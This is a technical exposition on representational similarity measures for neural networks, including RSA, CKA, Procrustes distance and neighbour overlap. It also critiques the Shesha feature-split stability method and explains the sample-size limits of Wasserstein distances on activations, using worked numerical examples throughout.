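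Take four prompts, A, B, C and D. Network 1 has one neuron, with activations 0, 1, 3 and 20. Network 2 has two neurons, with activations (0, 0), (1.8, 2.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (12, 16). Their RDMs contain these distances:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 1 |
| C and D | 17 | 19 |
| B and D | 19 | 17 |
| A and D | 20 | 20 |

The points in network 2 lie on a straight line at positions 0, 3, 1 and 20. The two clouds therefore have the same shape, but B and C have swapped places. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the clouds is zero. Scores that use the pairing can reflect the swap, but how strongly they do so varies greatly.

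### Correlating two RDMs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes an RDM for each network and correlates the entries below the diagonals:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(v(D_X), v(D_Y)),

where D_X and D_Y are the RDMs and v lists the n(n − 1)/2 distances in a fixed order. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a choice of two functions, an inner one that compares two inputs and an outer one that compares the two tables. The traditional outer function is Spearman's rank correlation, according to Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*.

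In the example, A–B and A–C exchange ranks 1 and 3, and C–D and B–D exchange ranks 4 and 5. The squared rank differences add up to 10, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 10/(6 × 35), or 0.71. The Pearson correlation is higher, at 0.98, because both networks place D so far from the other inputs that the distances to D account for nearly all the variation.

The choice of correlation can matter much less with realistic inputs. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used both correlations to analyze data from people viewing scenes, and the two sets of results for individual brain regions correlated at 0.99.

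A single unusual input can strongly affect either version, because it appears in n − 1 of the distances. The distances are also not independent, so a significance test that treats 276 distances between 24 objects as 276 data points will greatly overstate significance.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares Gram matrices instead of distances. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and let H = I − 11ᵀ/n, the matrix that subtracts the mean. Then

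CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices when each is written out as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the centred matrices are proportional.

In the example, the mean position is 6 in both networks, so the centred positions are (−6, −5, −3, 14) and (−6, −3, −5, 14). When both clouds lie on lines, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the positions, which here is (262/266)², or 0.97.

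Linear CKA, like RSA, compares RDMs, though it is defined with Gram matrices. Squaring the Euclidean distances in an RDM and then subtracting row and column means gives −2 times the centred Gram matrix. Xiong and colleagues make this connection for the centered kernel distance, an unnormalised relative of CKA. Squaring gives long distances more influence than they have in ordinary RSA.

Linear CKA can also avoid the n × n tables altogether. Kornblith and colleagues show that for centred activations it equals

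‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. These matrices have one row and one column per neuron, so 50,000 inputs are no problem for a layer of ordinary width.

Other versions of CKA replace the inner products in K and L with another measure of similarity. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel uses Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²)), which is close to 1 for nearby inputs and almost 0 for inputs several σ apart. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling a network leaves the score unchanged. In the example, the median distance is 10 in both networks. The score is 0.99 with σ = 8 but 0.79 with σ = 2, because the narrower kernel has clearly different values at distances of 1 and 3 but is almost 0 at both 17 and 20.

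Kornblith and colleagues tested these scores on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from a different random starting point. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 10.6% for plain canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unaffected by any invertible linear map. The RBF version of CKA did about as well as linear CKA when σ was at least 0.4 times the median distance, but its accuracy was only 80.6% at 0.2 times. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the measures achieved non-trivial accuracy, so CKA's large advantage may be limited to some architectures.

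High-variance directions dominate linear CKA. To see this, let the centred Gram matrices have eigenvalues λᵢ and μⱼ, with unit eigenvectors uᵢ and vⱼ. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along one principal direction of the cloud, and its eigenvector records where the inputs fall along that direction. Kornblith and colleagues show that

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²).

Suppose each cloud has two directions, with variances 10 and 1, and the two networks arrange the inputs identically along the large direction but in unrelated ways along the small one. CKA is then 100/101, or 0.99. The small direction has 9% of the variance, but the complete mismatch along it lowers the score by only 1%. In the image networks, two copies shared structure mainly in the largest directions. In the penultimate layer, this shared structure had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of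 image categories, so a high CKA there may mean little more than that both networks separate the categories.

CKA can also be low for networks with the same features. Suppose two networks each have one neuron for a prompt's topic and one for its length, and that topic and length are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If network 1 instead has ten copies of the topic neuron and network 2 has ten copies of the length neuron, linear CKA falls from 1 to 20/101, or about 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves in general that matching features do not guarantee a high CKA, because scaling or duplicating a feature changes its weight in the comparison.

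This weighting can change results on real data too. In the study of people viewing scenes, CKA and RSA scores for brain regions were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.91. But CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in one high-level visual region and lower alignment in early visual areas. The study attributes these differences to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

### Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap

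The Procrustes shape distance rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where both clouds are centred. If the networks differ in width, the researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. The best rotation has a closed form, and the result is

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσᵢ,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY. An angular version, θ = arccos(Σσᵢ/(‖X‖‖Y‖)), ignores overall scale.

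In the example, we can rotate the line in network 2 onto the line in network 1. A and D then land on their positions in network 1, while B and C are each 2 units from theirs, so the distance is √8, or about 2.83. The angle is about 10 degrees.

Procrustes distance also gives more weight to high-variance directions, but less so than CKA. In the case with variances 10 and 1, the cosine of the Procrustes angle is 10/11, or 0.91, compared with 0.99 for CKA, because the numerator of CKA sums the squares of the singular values. Williams and colleagues favour Procrustes-type distances partly because, unlike CKA and RSA, they are guaranteed to satisfy the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

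Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap discards almost everything except local order. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each network, Nₖˣ(i) and Nₖʸ(i), and average the fraction that they share:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)| / k.

With k = 1, the overlap in the example is 0. The nearest neighbours of A, B, C and D are respectively B, A, B and C in network 1, but C, C, A and B in network 2. With k = 2, the overlap is 1 because in both networks A, B and C have each other as neighbours and D has B and C. Moving D from 20 to 2,000 would change neither result.

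*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that unrelated networks have an average overlap of k/(n − 1) for n inputs. With four inputs and k = 2, this is 2/3, so the perfect score is weak evidence. The chance level of CKA instead depends on the ratio of neurons to inputs.

*The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) gives a reasonable argument for concentrating on neighbours. Once a network can reliably tell two inputs apart, moving them further apart does not make them easier to distinguish, so differences among long distances may be accidents of a particular network. Measurement noise often makes very short distances unreliable too. Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest replacing every distance below a threshold l with 0 and every distance above a threshold u with 1, and scaling those in between linearly, before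 correlating the RDMs.

The choice of thresholds can determine the result. In the example, l = 3 and u = 17 make the two RDMs identical, so their correlation is 1. With l = 1 and u = 3, the Pearson correlation is −0.14. In tests on simulated data and brain scans, the transformed RDMs identified corresponding network layers and brain regions as well as standard RSA did. This suggests that researchers can discard much of the information about long distances with little loss of accuracy, but it gives them little reason to abandon ordinary RDMs.

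Some scores combine CKA with nearest-neighbour comparison. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses a version of CKA that includes only pairs of inputs that are mutual k-nearest neighbours in both networks. This version still takes into account the size of the similarities but ignores distant pairs.

### What CKA implies about linear readouts

CKA has a more concrete interpretation, due to Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Choose a target z that assigns one number to each input, such as 1 for medical prompts and −1 for all others. With centred activations X, find the linear readout w that maximises

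zᵀXw/n − (b/2)‖w‖².

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the target, and the second penalises large weights, with b > 0 setting the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(nb), so the outputs Xw are proportional to Kz. The best readout from the other network has outputs proportional to Lz, so the inner product of the two sets of outputs is proportional to zᵀKLz.

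For random targets z whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs, the average of zᵀKLz is tr(KL). Dividing this by √(tr(K²) tr(L²)), where tr(K²) and tr(L²) are the same averages for each network with itself, gives linear CKA. A high CKA therefore means that the best readouts from the two networks produce similar outputs on average over these targets.

A high CKA does not mean that the two representations' readouts agree on any particular target. In the four-prompt example, the two sets of outputs have a cosine of 0.985 for a target that separates D from the rest, but −0.985 for a target of 1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for the other two. In the second case, both readouts place B above C by the same margin, but one gives D a value of −28 and the other 28, up to a common factor. CKA is still 0.97 because targets that depend on D produce much larger outputs and dominate the average.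 Harvey and colleagues also derive scores for the best and worst possible target, which would reveal such a disagreement.

The random targets also differ from most real tasks in assigning unrelated values to two paraphrases of the same sentence. Harvey and colleagues sketch an extension to smoother targets but leave a full study to future work.

Researchers usually train a different readout from the one in this result. Ordinary ridge regression penalises errors, so it can amplify a low-variance feature when that feature predicts the target. Harvey and colleagues show that averaging over ridge readouts gives a different measure, the GULP distance, and that penalising the size of the outputs instead of the weights gives CCA. In the example with duplicated neurons, ordinary regression can recover topic and length perfectly from either network, although the CKA between the networks is only 0.20.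 A low CKA is therefore not good evidence that one network lacks information that the other has.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a definition under which two representations are equivalent if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Networks 1 and 2 satisfy this for the four prompts, since each gives every prompt a distinct activation. But the definition doesn't account for how easily a later layer could use the information, which is the main reason for studying geometry.

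Procrustes distance provides a stronger guarantee than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance, after suitable normalisation, implies a small average squared difference between the readouts' outputs. A small average difference implies a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two normalised Gram matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions.

None of these results shows that a network uses what a readout can extract. A difference in geometry also doesn't show that two networks work differently. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on three tasks. Its CKA scores group the networks by architecture, even though, as Harvey and colleagues note, networks with different architectures performed the same task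 with similar dynamical algorithms.

### Turning paired scores into stability tests

Like the soft matching distance, these scores cannot directly compare two disjoint samples, because the samples have no paired rows. If the samples were the same size, the formula would still return a number, but it would depend on the arbitrary order of the rows. Gröger and colleagues deliberately shuffle rows to find the score that unrelated representations receive. Computing CKA between two disjoint samples of news articles in the same layer would give roughly this chance-level score, even though the population geometry is identical.

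One solution is again to recompute a score between two layers or two models on the second sample. Kornblith and colleagues did something similar with networks trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 categories. They compared the networks on test images from each collection, and both times the early layers were similar across training sets.

The four-prompt example shows how much such a score can change. Suppose the second sample contains A, B and C but not D:

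| Score | A, B, C and D | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (Pearson) | 0.98 | −1 |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.71 | −1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Procrustes angle | 10° | 82° |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 0 | 0 |

A researcher using CKA on the full sample would conclude that the networks have nearly the same geometry, but this conclusion depends entirely on input D. Leaving out one input at a time can reveal such cases with little computation. The neighbour overlap is stable here only because it was already at its minimum.

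Recomputing a score on another sample tests whether the relation between two representations is stable, not whether the geometry of either one is. If both networks arrange news articles in clusters and computer code along a line, their CKA could be 0.95 on both samples even though each network's geometry differs between them. To study a single network without a second one affecting the result, a researcher can correlate its RDM with a table fixed in advance, such as one with 0 for prompts on the same topic and 1 for prompts on different topics.

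Disjoint samples can also be paired by category. If both samples contain many prompts on each of 24 topics, averaging the activations within each topic gives one matrix per sample, with a row for each topic. Comparing the two matrices' RDMs shows whether the arrangement of the topics is stable, but averaging hides any change in how prompts are arranged within a topic.

The other solution is to pair each input with a perturbed copy, such as a paraphrase or a slightly noisy image. Row i of X is then the response to the original, and row i of Y is the response to its copy. A score near 1 shows that the perturbation largely preserved the relations the score gives weight to. Suppose the positions 0, 3, 1 and 20 came from paraphrases of the four prompts, passed through the same layer as the originals. B and C would have exchanged places, and every prompt would have a different nearest neighbour.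 The Wasserstein distance would still be zero, because the set of points is the same, and the CKA of 0.97 would suggest that the layer was very robust.

Since both versions pass through the same layer, they share coordinates, and the researcher can also measure how far each point moved. This can reveal a shift common to every input, which doesn't affect any of these paired scores if the RDMs use Euclidean distances. If adding "Answer briefly" to every prompt moved all the activations by the same vector v, the scores would be perfect, but the output of a linear probe with weights w, trained on the original prompts, would change by w · v on every input. That could be enough to change its classifications.

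## Splitting the features instead of the inputs

Transport distances and scores on shared inputs both compare two clouds. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju proposes that stability is a property of a single representation, distinct from its similarity to another one. The January 2026 version of the paper illustrates this with a poor analogy to a library, where reshuffling the books leaves the inventory unchanged but stops readers from finding anything. Unlike an inventory, CKA and RSA can detect when inputs change places. The revised version states the idea more carefully, as whether different subsets of a layer's neurons give the same geometry. It treats this as separate from whether two representations are similar or whether a representation supports a task.

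### The Shesha algorithm

Raju's method, called Shesha after a Hindu deity, takes an activation matrix with n inputs and d neurons:

1. Split the neurons at random into two halves of equal size.
2. For each half, compute the cosine distance between every pair of inputs, 1 − xᵢ · xⱼ/(‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖), using only the neurons in that half. This gives two RDMs.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two RDMs.
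4. Repeat with new random splits, 30 in total, and average the correlations.

The average is the layer's feature-split stability. A score of 1 means the two halves always rank the pairs of inputs in the same order, and a score near 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

Raju gives an example with four neurons and four inputs, whose activations are (2, 1, 2, 1), (2, −1, 2, −1), (−2, 1, −2, 1) and (−2, −1, −2, −1). Neurons 1 and 3 are identical, and so are neurons 2 and 4. Of the three ways to split the neurons in half, two put one neuron from each identical pair in each half, so the RDMs match and the correlation is 1. The third puts neurons 1 and 3 in one half and neurons 2 and 4 in the other. Inputs 1 and 2 then have the same activations in the first half, while inputs 1 and 3 have the same activations in the second, and the correlation is −0.5. The average over the three splits is 0.5.

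The score therefore measures how redundantly the neurons encode the geometry, not whether the geometry is reproducible across inputs. A layer can score zero when its geometry is perfectly reproducible. Raju simulated 256 independent, normally distributed neurons on 200 inputs and got a score of −0.001. The score was near zero because one half of the neurons contains no information about distances in the other half, but another large sample from this distribution would have almost the same covariance matrix.

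The score changes little with the number of inputs. Across 15 vision models and two image collections, estimates from 400 and 1,600 images differed by 0.012 on average. So 400 images are enough to estimate the score for those collections, but a different kind of image could give a different score.

### Variants that split the inputs

The January version also defined a sample-split variant, meant to measure robustness to the choice of inputs. The revised version says this variant needs repeated observations of the same conditions. A researcher would divide the repeats into two groups, estimate a representation of the conditions from each, and correlate the two RDMs. The revised paper does not use or evaluate this method.

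The function `sample_split` in the accompanying software package, Shesha, samples the inputs instead of splitting the features. It draws two random subsamples, each with 40% of the inputs, computes an RDM for each, and correlates the two lists of distances in the order in which it drew the inputs. As with CKA between disjoint samples, the entries are not matched by input, so the expected correlation is close to zero for any layer. A low value is therefore not evidence of instability, although Shesha's user guide, *Unsupervised Metrics*, describes the result as robustness to which data points are observed.

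The package's `anchor_stability` function has a similar problem. It measures distances from a fixed set of anchor inputs to two disjoint sets of other inputs, and correlates the two tables of distances. Paired entries in the tables share an anchor but involve different other inputs. The correlation could still be meaningful if some anchors were farther from everything than others, but by default the function first replaces each anchor's distances with their ranks, which removes these differences.

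According to Shesha's *Changelog* (2026), the package gained a more useful option on 28 May 2026. It resamples the inputs many times, recomputes feature-split stability each time and reports a confidence interval. The interval shows how much the score depends on the sample, but not how much the geometry depends on it.

### Dependence on the choice of axes

Multiplying all activations by a constant or reordering the neurons does not change feature-split stability. Applying a strictly increasing function to the distances also leaves it unchanged, because Spearman correlation uses only ranks. Shifting the activations can change the score because cosine distance depends on the origin, and rotating them can change it because rotation alters what each half of the coordinates contains.

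In the four-neuron example, we can rotate the cloud so that its principal directions become the axes. Two coordinates are then zero for every input, and dropping them leaves (2√2, √2), (2√2, −√2), (−2√2, √2) and (−2√2, −√2). The only possible split compares the first coordinate with the second, so the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The rotation preserves every distance and angle in the full cloud, and the CKA between the two versions is 1.

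Raju also tried this on a larger simulated representation with 200 inputs and 64 neurons. Five underlying variables, mixed at random into all the neurons, produced nearly all of the variation. The score was high, at 0.903, because any 32 neurons contain mixtures of all five variables. Rotating the activations into their own eigenbasis reduced the score to −0.008, while CKA between the original and rotated versions was 1.000. The score fell because a few coordinates now held nearly all the variance, and each half of the split received only some of them.

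This result could mean that the score measures something real that CKA does not. Networks usually apply their nonlinear functions to neurons one at a time, so the neurons are not arbitrary axes. Pruning or ablating neurons, or training a probe on a subset of them, also depends on these particular coordinates. Deleting half the neurons from Raju's original simulated layer would preserve most of its geometry, but deleting half the coordinates from the rotated version would not.

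The score may instead reflect an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a layer's activations X go straight into a linear map with weights W. If we replace X with XQ, where Q is a rotation, and W with QᵀW, the output is the same on every input, but the stability score could fall from 0.903 to about zero. This matters for Raju's vision results because they come from the penultimate layer, which usually feeds a linear classifier.

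Raju accepts this concern, and says that the score is not an intrinsic property of the represented manifold and is most useful when the coordinates are part of the analysis. This is reasonable, but it makes the score much less general than the "missing axis" of representations in the paper's title. One could test whether the neurons matter in a given layer by comparing the layer's score with its scores after many random rotations. If they are about the same, the actual neurons are no more redundant than arbitrary axes.

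### The revised claim about similarity

To find out whether stability and similarity are related, Raju computed both for 2,463 configurations from seven domains: language, vision, audio, video, protein sequences, gene expression in single cells, and recordings from mouse brains. Of these, 79 were original representations, and the rest were versions altered by, for example, adding noise, removing neurons or projecting onto principal components (PCA). Raju measured each configuration's similarity as its average CKA with three reference versions: the original, a PCA projection and a standardised copy.

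| Transformation | Configurations | Correlation between stability and CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of neurons | 201 | +0.92 |
| Random projection | 395 | +0.89 |
| Neurons with the highest variance | 287 | +0.62 |
| Added noise | 395 | +0.58 |
| Normalisation | 158 | +0.34 |
| None | 79 | +0.31 |
| PCA | 948 | −0.47 |

The January version emphasised the correlation over all configurations, given as about 0.01 in the abstract and −0.01 in the results, and presented it as strong evidence that stability and similarity are distinct. The revised version does not interpret this pooled correlation, and instead reports correlations of +0.75 for the transformations other than PCA and −0.47 under PCA compression. The software's changelog still lists reproducing the 0.01 finding as a reason to use the package.

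The revision is right that the pooled correlation is near zero because positive and negative relationships cancel out. The balance between them depends on how many configurations of each type Raju included. PCA accounts for 38% of the configurations, and with fewer PCA configurations the pooled correlation would have been positive.

The negative correlation under PCA is also hard to interpret because Raju's PCA both compresses the activations and replaces the neurons with principal axes. The January version attributed the correlation to compression, which supposedly damages fine structure that CKA overlooks, but the rotation examples show that changing the axes can greatly lower the score without losing any information. In a separate test on 15 vision models, reducing the activations to 64 principal components lowered the average score from 0.620 to −0.112. A fairer test of compression would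 keep the leading components but map the result back to the original neurons. Raju makes no claim about that case, but the score would probably stay high, since the same number of neurons would encode fewer directions.

Simulations do not support the idea that feature-split stability is especially sensitive to fine structure either. In one experiment, Raju removed the largest principal component from a simulated representation. CKA with the original fell from 1 to 0.273, while stability fell only from 0.981 to 0.955. The January version presented this as a weakness of CKA. However, the singular values were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first component contributed about 92% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalue formula for CKA then gives √0.076, or about 0.28. The large drop in CKA correctly reflected the removal of most of what CKA gives weight to, while the stability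 score compared the two halves of what remained.

Raju later added noise only to the 478 smallest of 512 components, which together held 10% of the variance. If the stability score were more sensitive to fine structure than CKA, it should have changed first, but it did not. At low noise levels, stability stayed at its baseline of 0.971 and CKA stayed above 0.999.

In other simulations, the stability score behaved as its definition suggests. When Raju mixed a shared signal with independent noise in 21 different proportions, the score rose with the share of signal (rank correlation 0.997). Two unrelated representations with strong internal signals each had a stability of 0.70, but the CKA between them was 0.001. Pure noise and a slightly altered copy of it had a CKA of 0.978 and a stability near zero. Neither score therefore determines the other, which is unsurprising because a representation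 is similar to a near-copy of itself whatever its internal structure.

### Stability and transfer in vision models

Raju also computed feature-split stability for 170 pretrained vision models on six image collections, and compared it with LogME, an estimate of how well a model's features predict the labels of a new task. On the flower photographs in Flowers-102, the largest DINOv2 model ranked third of 170 on LogME but 168th on stability, with a stability score of 0.152. It was in the bottom quarter for stability on every collection except EuroSAT, where it scored 0.987 and ranked fourth.

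The January version, which covered 93 or 94 models, described a "geometric tax", meaning that models that transferred well tended to be less stable. In the larger benchmark, the correlation between transfer and stability across 36 model families was +0.21 and not statistically significant. CLIP models often did well on both, and DINOv3 was much more stable than DINOv2 while still transferring well. Raju now uses "geometric tax" only to describe individual cases. Another early finding, that architectures that process images at several scales are more stable, first held on five of the six collections but now holds on only one. The advantage of contrastively trained models such as CLIP over self-supervised ones held on all six.

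DINOv2's low scores may reflect the high dimensionality of its representations rather than fragile geometry. Raju notes that low dimensionality cannot explain them, since the family has the highest participation ratio in the benchmark. If a cloud varies in only a few directions and each is spread over many neurons, any half of the neurons will capture them all, but this becomes harder as the number of directions grows. Consistent with this, the family's participation ratio was far higher on CIFAR-10, where the largest model scored 0.414, than on EuroSAT. Whatever the explanation, the same network can look extremely stable or extremely unstable depending on the images.

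A training experiment gives cleaner evidence that feature-split stability can change. Raju trained small image networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work well when changed slightly. On CIFAR-10, the stability score rose from 0.806 with ordinary training to 0.872, and it was higher for all 15 random seeds. CKA with the ordinary networks fell to 0.938, but it was already down to 0.949 at the weakest setting, so much of that drop may reflect differences between training runs.

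### Stability and the variability of probes

If two halves of a layer give different geometries, probes trained on different halves might also perform differently. To test this, Raju trained logistic-regression probes on 100 random halves of each vision model's features and measured the standard deviation of their accuracy. A negative correlation with stability means that accuracy varied less between probes in more stable models. Since accuracy might also vary less when the features suit the task, Raju controlled for LogME, which estimates that fit.

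| Image collection | Stability alone | Stability, controlling for LogME | LogME, controlling for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.86 |
| DTD (textures) | −0.41 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| EuroSAT | −0.69 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.71 |
| Flowers-102 | +0.38 | +0.09 | −0.83 |

With the control, more stable models had less variable probes on five of the six collections, and there was no significant relationship on Flowers-102. LogME, which measures how well the features suit the task, was the stronger predictor on all six. It is therefore the better first check of whether a probe will depend on the choice of neurons, though the stability score adds some information.

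This is direct evidence for the narrower use of the score, but only for linear probes on subsets of neurons. Raju did not test ablation, activation patching or steering in the revised paper, although the January version had promoted the method for steering and for detecting drift. The probe experiment varied only the choice of neurons and used the same training and test images throughout, so it provides no evidence about whether a probe trained on one sample of inputs would work on another.

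## How many samples a transport distance needs

Feature-split stability and the scores on shared inputs cannot directly compare two disjoint samples of inputs. Wasserstein distances can, but sampling error is a serious objection to using them on activations. In high dimensions, the measured distance between two samples from the same distribution is large, even though the true distance is zero. The average measured distance between two such samples is the sampling floor, and in a wide layer it can exceed any real difference a researcher hopes to detect.

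### Why the error shrinks like n^(−1/d)

Suppose a layer's activations are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and we draw n of them. If we center a cube with sides of length 2r on each sampled point, these cubes have a total volume of at most n(2r)ᵈ. When we choose r so that this bound equals ½, at least half of the distribution lies farther than r from every sampled point. Turning the sample into the full distribution then requires moving at least half of the mass a distance of r or more, so W₁ is at least r/2 = ¼(2n)^(−1/d).

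Weed and Bach (2017) prove a general version of this bound in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*. Their bound holds for any n points, so choosing the points differently cannot improve the rate.

Chewi and colleagues prove an upper bound that shrinks at the same rate by constructing a transport plan in stages. They cut the large cube into small ones and match as much mass as possible inside each, so no mass in this stage travels farther than a small cube's diagonal. Some small cubes contain too many sampled points and others too few, so the plan then matches the leftover mass inside larger cubes, then in still larger ones, up to the whole cube. Smaller cubes shorten the distances in the first stage but leave more mass unmatched. A good compromise is to use roughly as many small cubes as points, which gives them sides of about n^(−1/d). For d ≥ 3,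 the average W₁ between the sample and the distribution is then at most a constant times √d · n^(−1/d). In one dimension the rate is n^(−1/2), and in two it is the same up to a logarithmic factor.

The upper bound requires bounded activations, and the lower bound requires a distribution with a density, so that it fills all d dimensions. For Wₚ, the n^(−1/d) rate applies when d is greater than 2p. Both bounds apply to the distance between a sample and its population, but the average W₁ between two samples of n points is one to two times as large.

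Halving the error therefore takes about 2ᵈ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much when d = 10.

### Two samples from one normal distribution

If we draw two samples of 1,000 points each from a standard normal distribution in d = 768 dimensions, a common width for small language models, and pair the points at random, the difference in each coordinate has variance 2. The mean squared distance between paired points is therefore 2d = 1,536.

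To see how much the best matching can improve on this, write the squared distance as

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y.

The squared lengths add up to the same total in every matching, so the best matching depends only on the inner products. For a given x, the inner products with the 1,000 points in the other sample are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 27.7, the typical length of x. The largest of 1,000 such values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, or about 90. Even if each x could be matched to the point with the largest inner product, regardless of whether that point was already taken, the mean squared distance would fall only to 1,536 − 180 = 1,356. Going through the first sample and matching each x to the best point still available gives about 1,374. The optimum lies between these two values, so W₂ is about 37, although the true distance is zero.

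The optimal matching lowers the mean squared distance by only about 11% because almost all the points are nearly perpendicular to each other, and no point has a close neighbour in the other sample. More data would barely lower W₂, which would still be about 36 with a million points in each sample.

Now suppose the second distribution is shifted by a vector of length 10, so the true distance is 10. The shift adds about 100 to the squared estimate, so the estimated W₂ rises from about 37 to 38.3. This estimate is nearly useless because it is almost four times the true distance.

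### The scatter is much smaller than the bias

The floor is a bias that is nearly the same for every pair of samples. In the example with 1,000 points, the squared distance has a standard deviation of only about 2 across pairs, and most of that comes from random variation in the lengths of the points. A researcher who knew the floor would easily detect an increase of 100.

Weed and Bach prove that this is a general property of bounded distributions. If no two points are more than 1 apart, replacing one of the n sampled points changes Wₚᵖ by at most 1/n, so the chance that Wₚᵖ exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), whatever the dimension. With 1,000 points, there is at most a 5% chance that W₁ exceeds its average by more than 0.039 times the greatest possible distance between two points.

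The raw number therefore can't be read as the distance between two populations, but the objection is much weaker against comparing it with a baseline from samples of the same size. Splitting or permuting the data can supply that baseline. It has to come from the distributions being compared, because the floor depends on the spread of the activations as well as their dimension. If activations from computer code form a cloud with the same shape as those from news articles but twice the spread, their floor is twice as high.

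### Intrinsic dimension and scale

Real activations probably do not fill all 768 dimensions, and Weed and Bach's main result is that the rate depends on the dimension of the region they occupy. They measure this dimension by counting the balls of diameter ε needed to cover almost all of the distribution. If that number grows like ε⁻ᵏ as ε shrinks, the error falls roughly like n^(−1/k), provided k is greater than 2p. For activations spread over a smooth surface, k is the dimension of the surface, however many neurons the layer has.

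The rate can also change as n grows, because a small sample reveals only the coarse structure of a cloud. Suppose all the activations lie in m balls of radius Δ, and the whole cloud has diameter 1. From a distance the balls look like m single points, and most of the error comes from random variation in how many sampled points land in each. Weed and Bach show that

average Wₚᵖ ≤ (9ᵖ + 3)√(m/n)

as long as n is at most m(2Δ)^(−2p). With ten balls of radius 0.01 and p = 1, this n^(−1/2) rate lasts up to 25,000 inputs, even if each ball is 768-dimensional inside. The constant is loose, though. With 1,000 inputs the bound is 1.2, which is larger than the cloud.

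A similar result holds for clouds that lie close to, but not exactly on, a low-dimensional set. If every activation is within 0.01 of a suitably regular five-dimensional set, the five-dimensional rate applies up to about 41 million inputs.

How much this helps depends on the size of k. For the published estimates for language model layers, which range from 5 to 38, the rate implies the following:

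| Intrinsic dimension | Increase in data needed to halve the error | Error left after increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 50% |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 71% |
| 38 | about 270 billion times | 83% |

So the Wasserstein distance is usable when the intrinsic dimension is about 5, but not when it is about 20. Published estimates of the dimension are probably too low, as Schulte and Rügamer showed. But they describe the cloud at the scale of nearest neighbours, and the coarser structure that causes most of the error in a small sample may be simpler. Measuring the floor directly is safer than predicting it from an estimated dimension.

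### A bound on generalisation error

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, use this convergence rate to bound the gap between a network's average loss on a sample and its average loss on the whole population. The argument treats the layers after layer k as a function of that layer's activations. If the loss changes by at most L̄ₖ per unit of distance in activation space, its averages over two activation distributions differ by at most L̄ₖ times the Wasserstein distance W₁ between them. The convergence rate then limits W₁. With probability at least 1 − δ,

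population loss ≤ sample loss + L̄ₖ(Cₖ n^(−1/(dₖ+ε)) + Dₖ√(log(2(L+1)/δ)/2n)) + label terms.

Here dₖ is the intrinsic dimension of the activations at layer k, Dₖ is the cloud's diameter, L is the number of layers, Cₖ is a constant and ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. The first term in the brackets is the bias, and the second accounts for scatter. The label terms arise because labels are discrete and do not vary smoothly with the activations. The proof replaces each label with the best prediction from the activations, and part of the resulting error does not shrink as n grows. The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest bound gives the best guarantee.

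Yu and colleagues trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) on handwritten digits and varied n from 100 to 1,500. The logarithm of the Wasserstein distance rose roughly linearly with the intrinsic dimension and fell roughly linearly with log n, as the theory predicts. They also trained five image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and analysed each category separately. Categories with a higher intrinsic dimension in the final layer had larger distances between validation and test activations and a larger gap between training and test loss. Since validation and test images come from nearly the same distribution, the distance between their activations is essentially the sampling floor.

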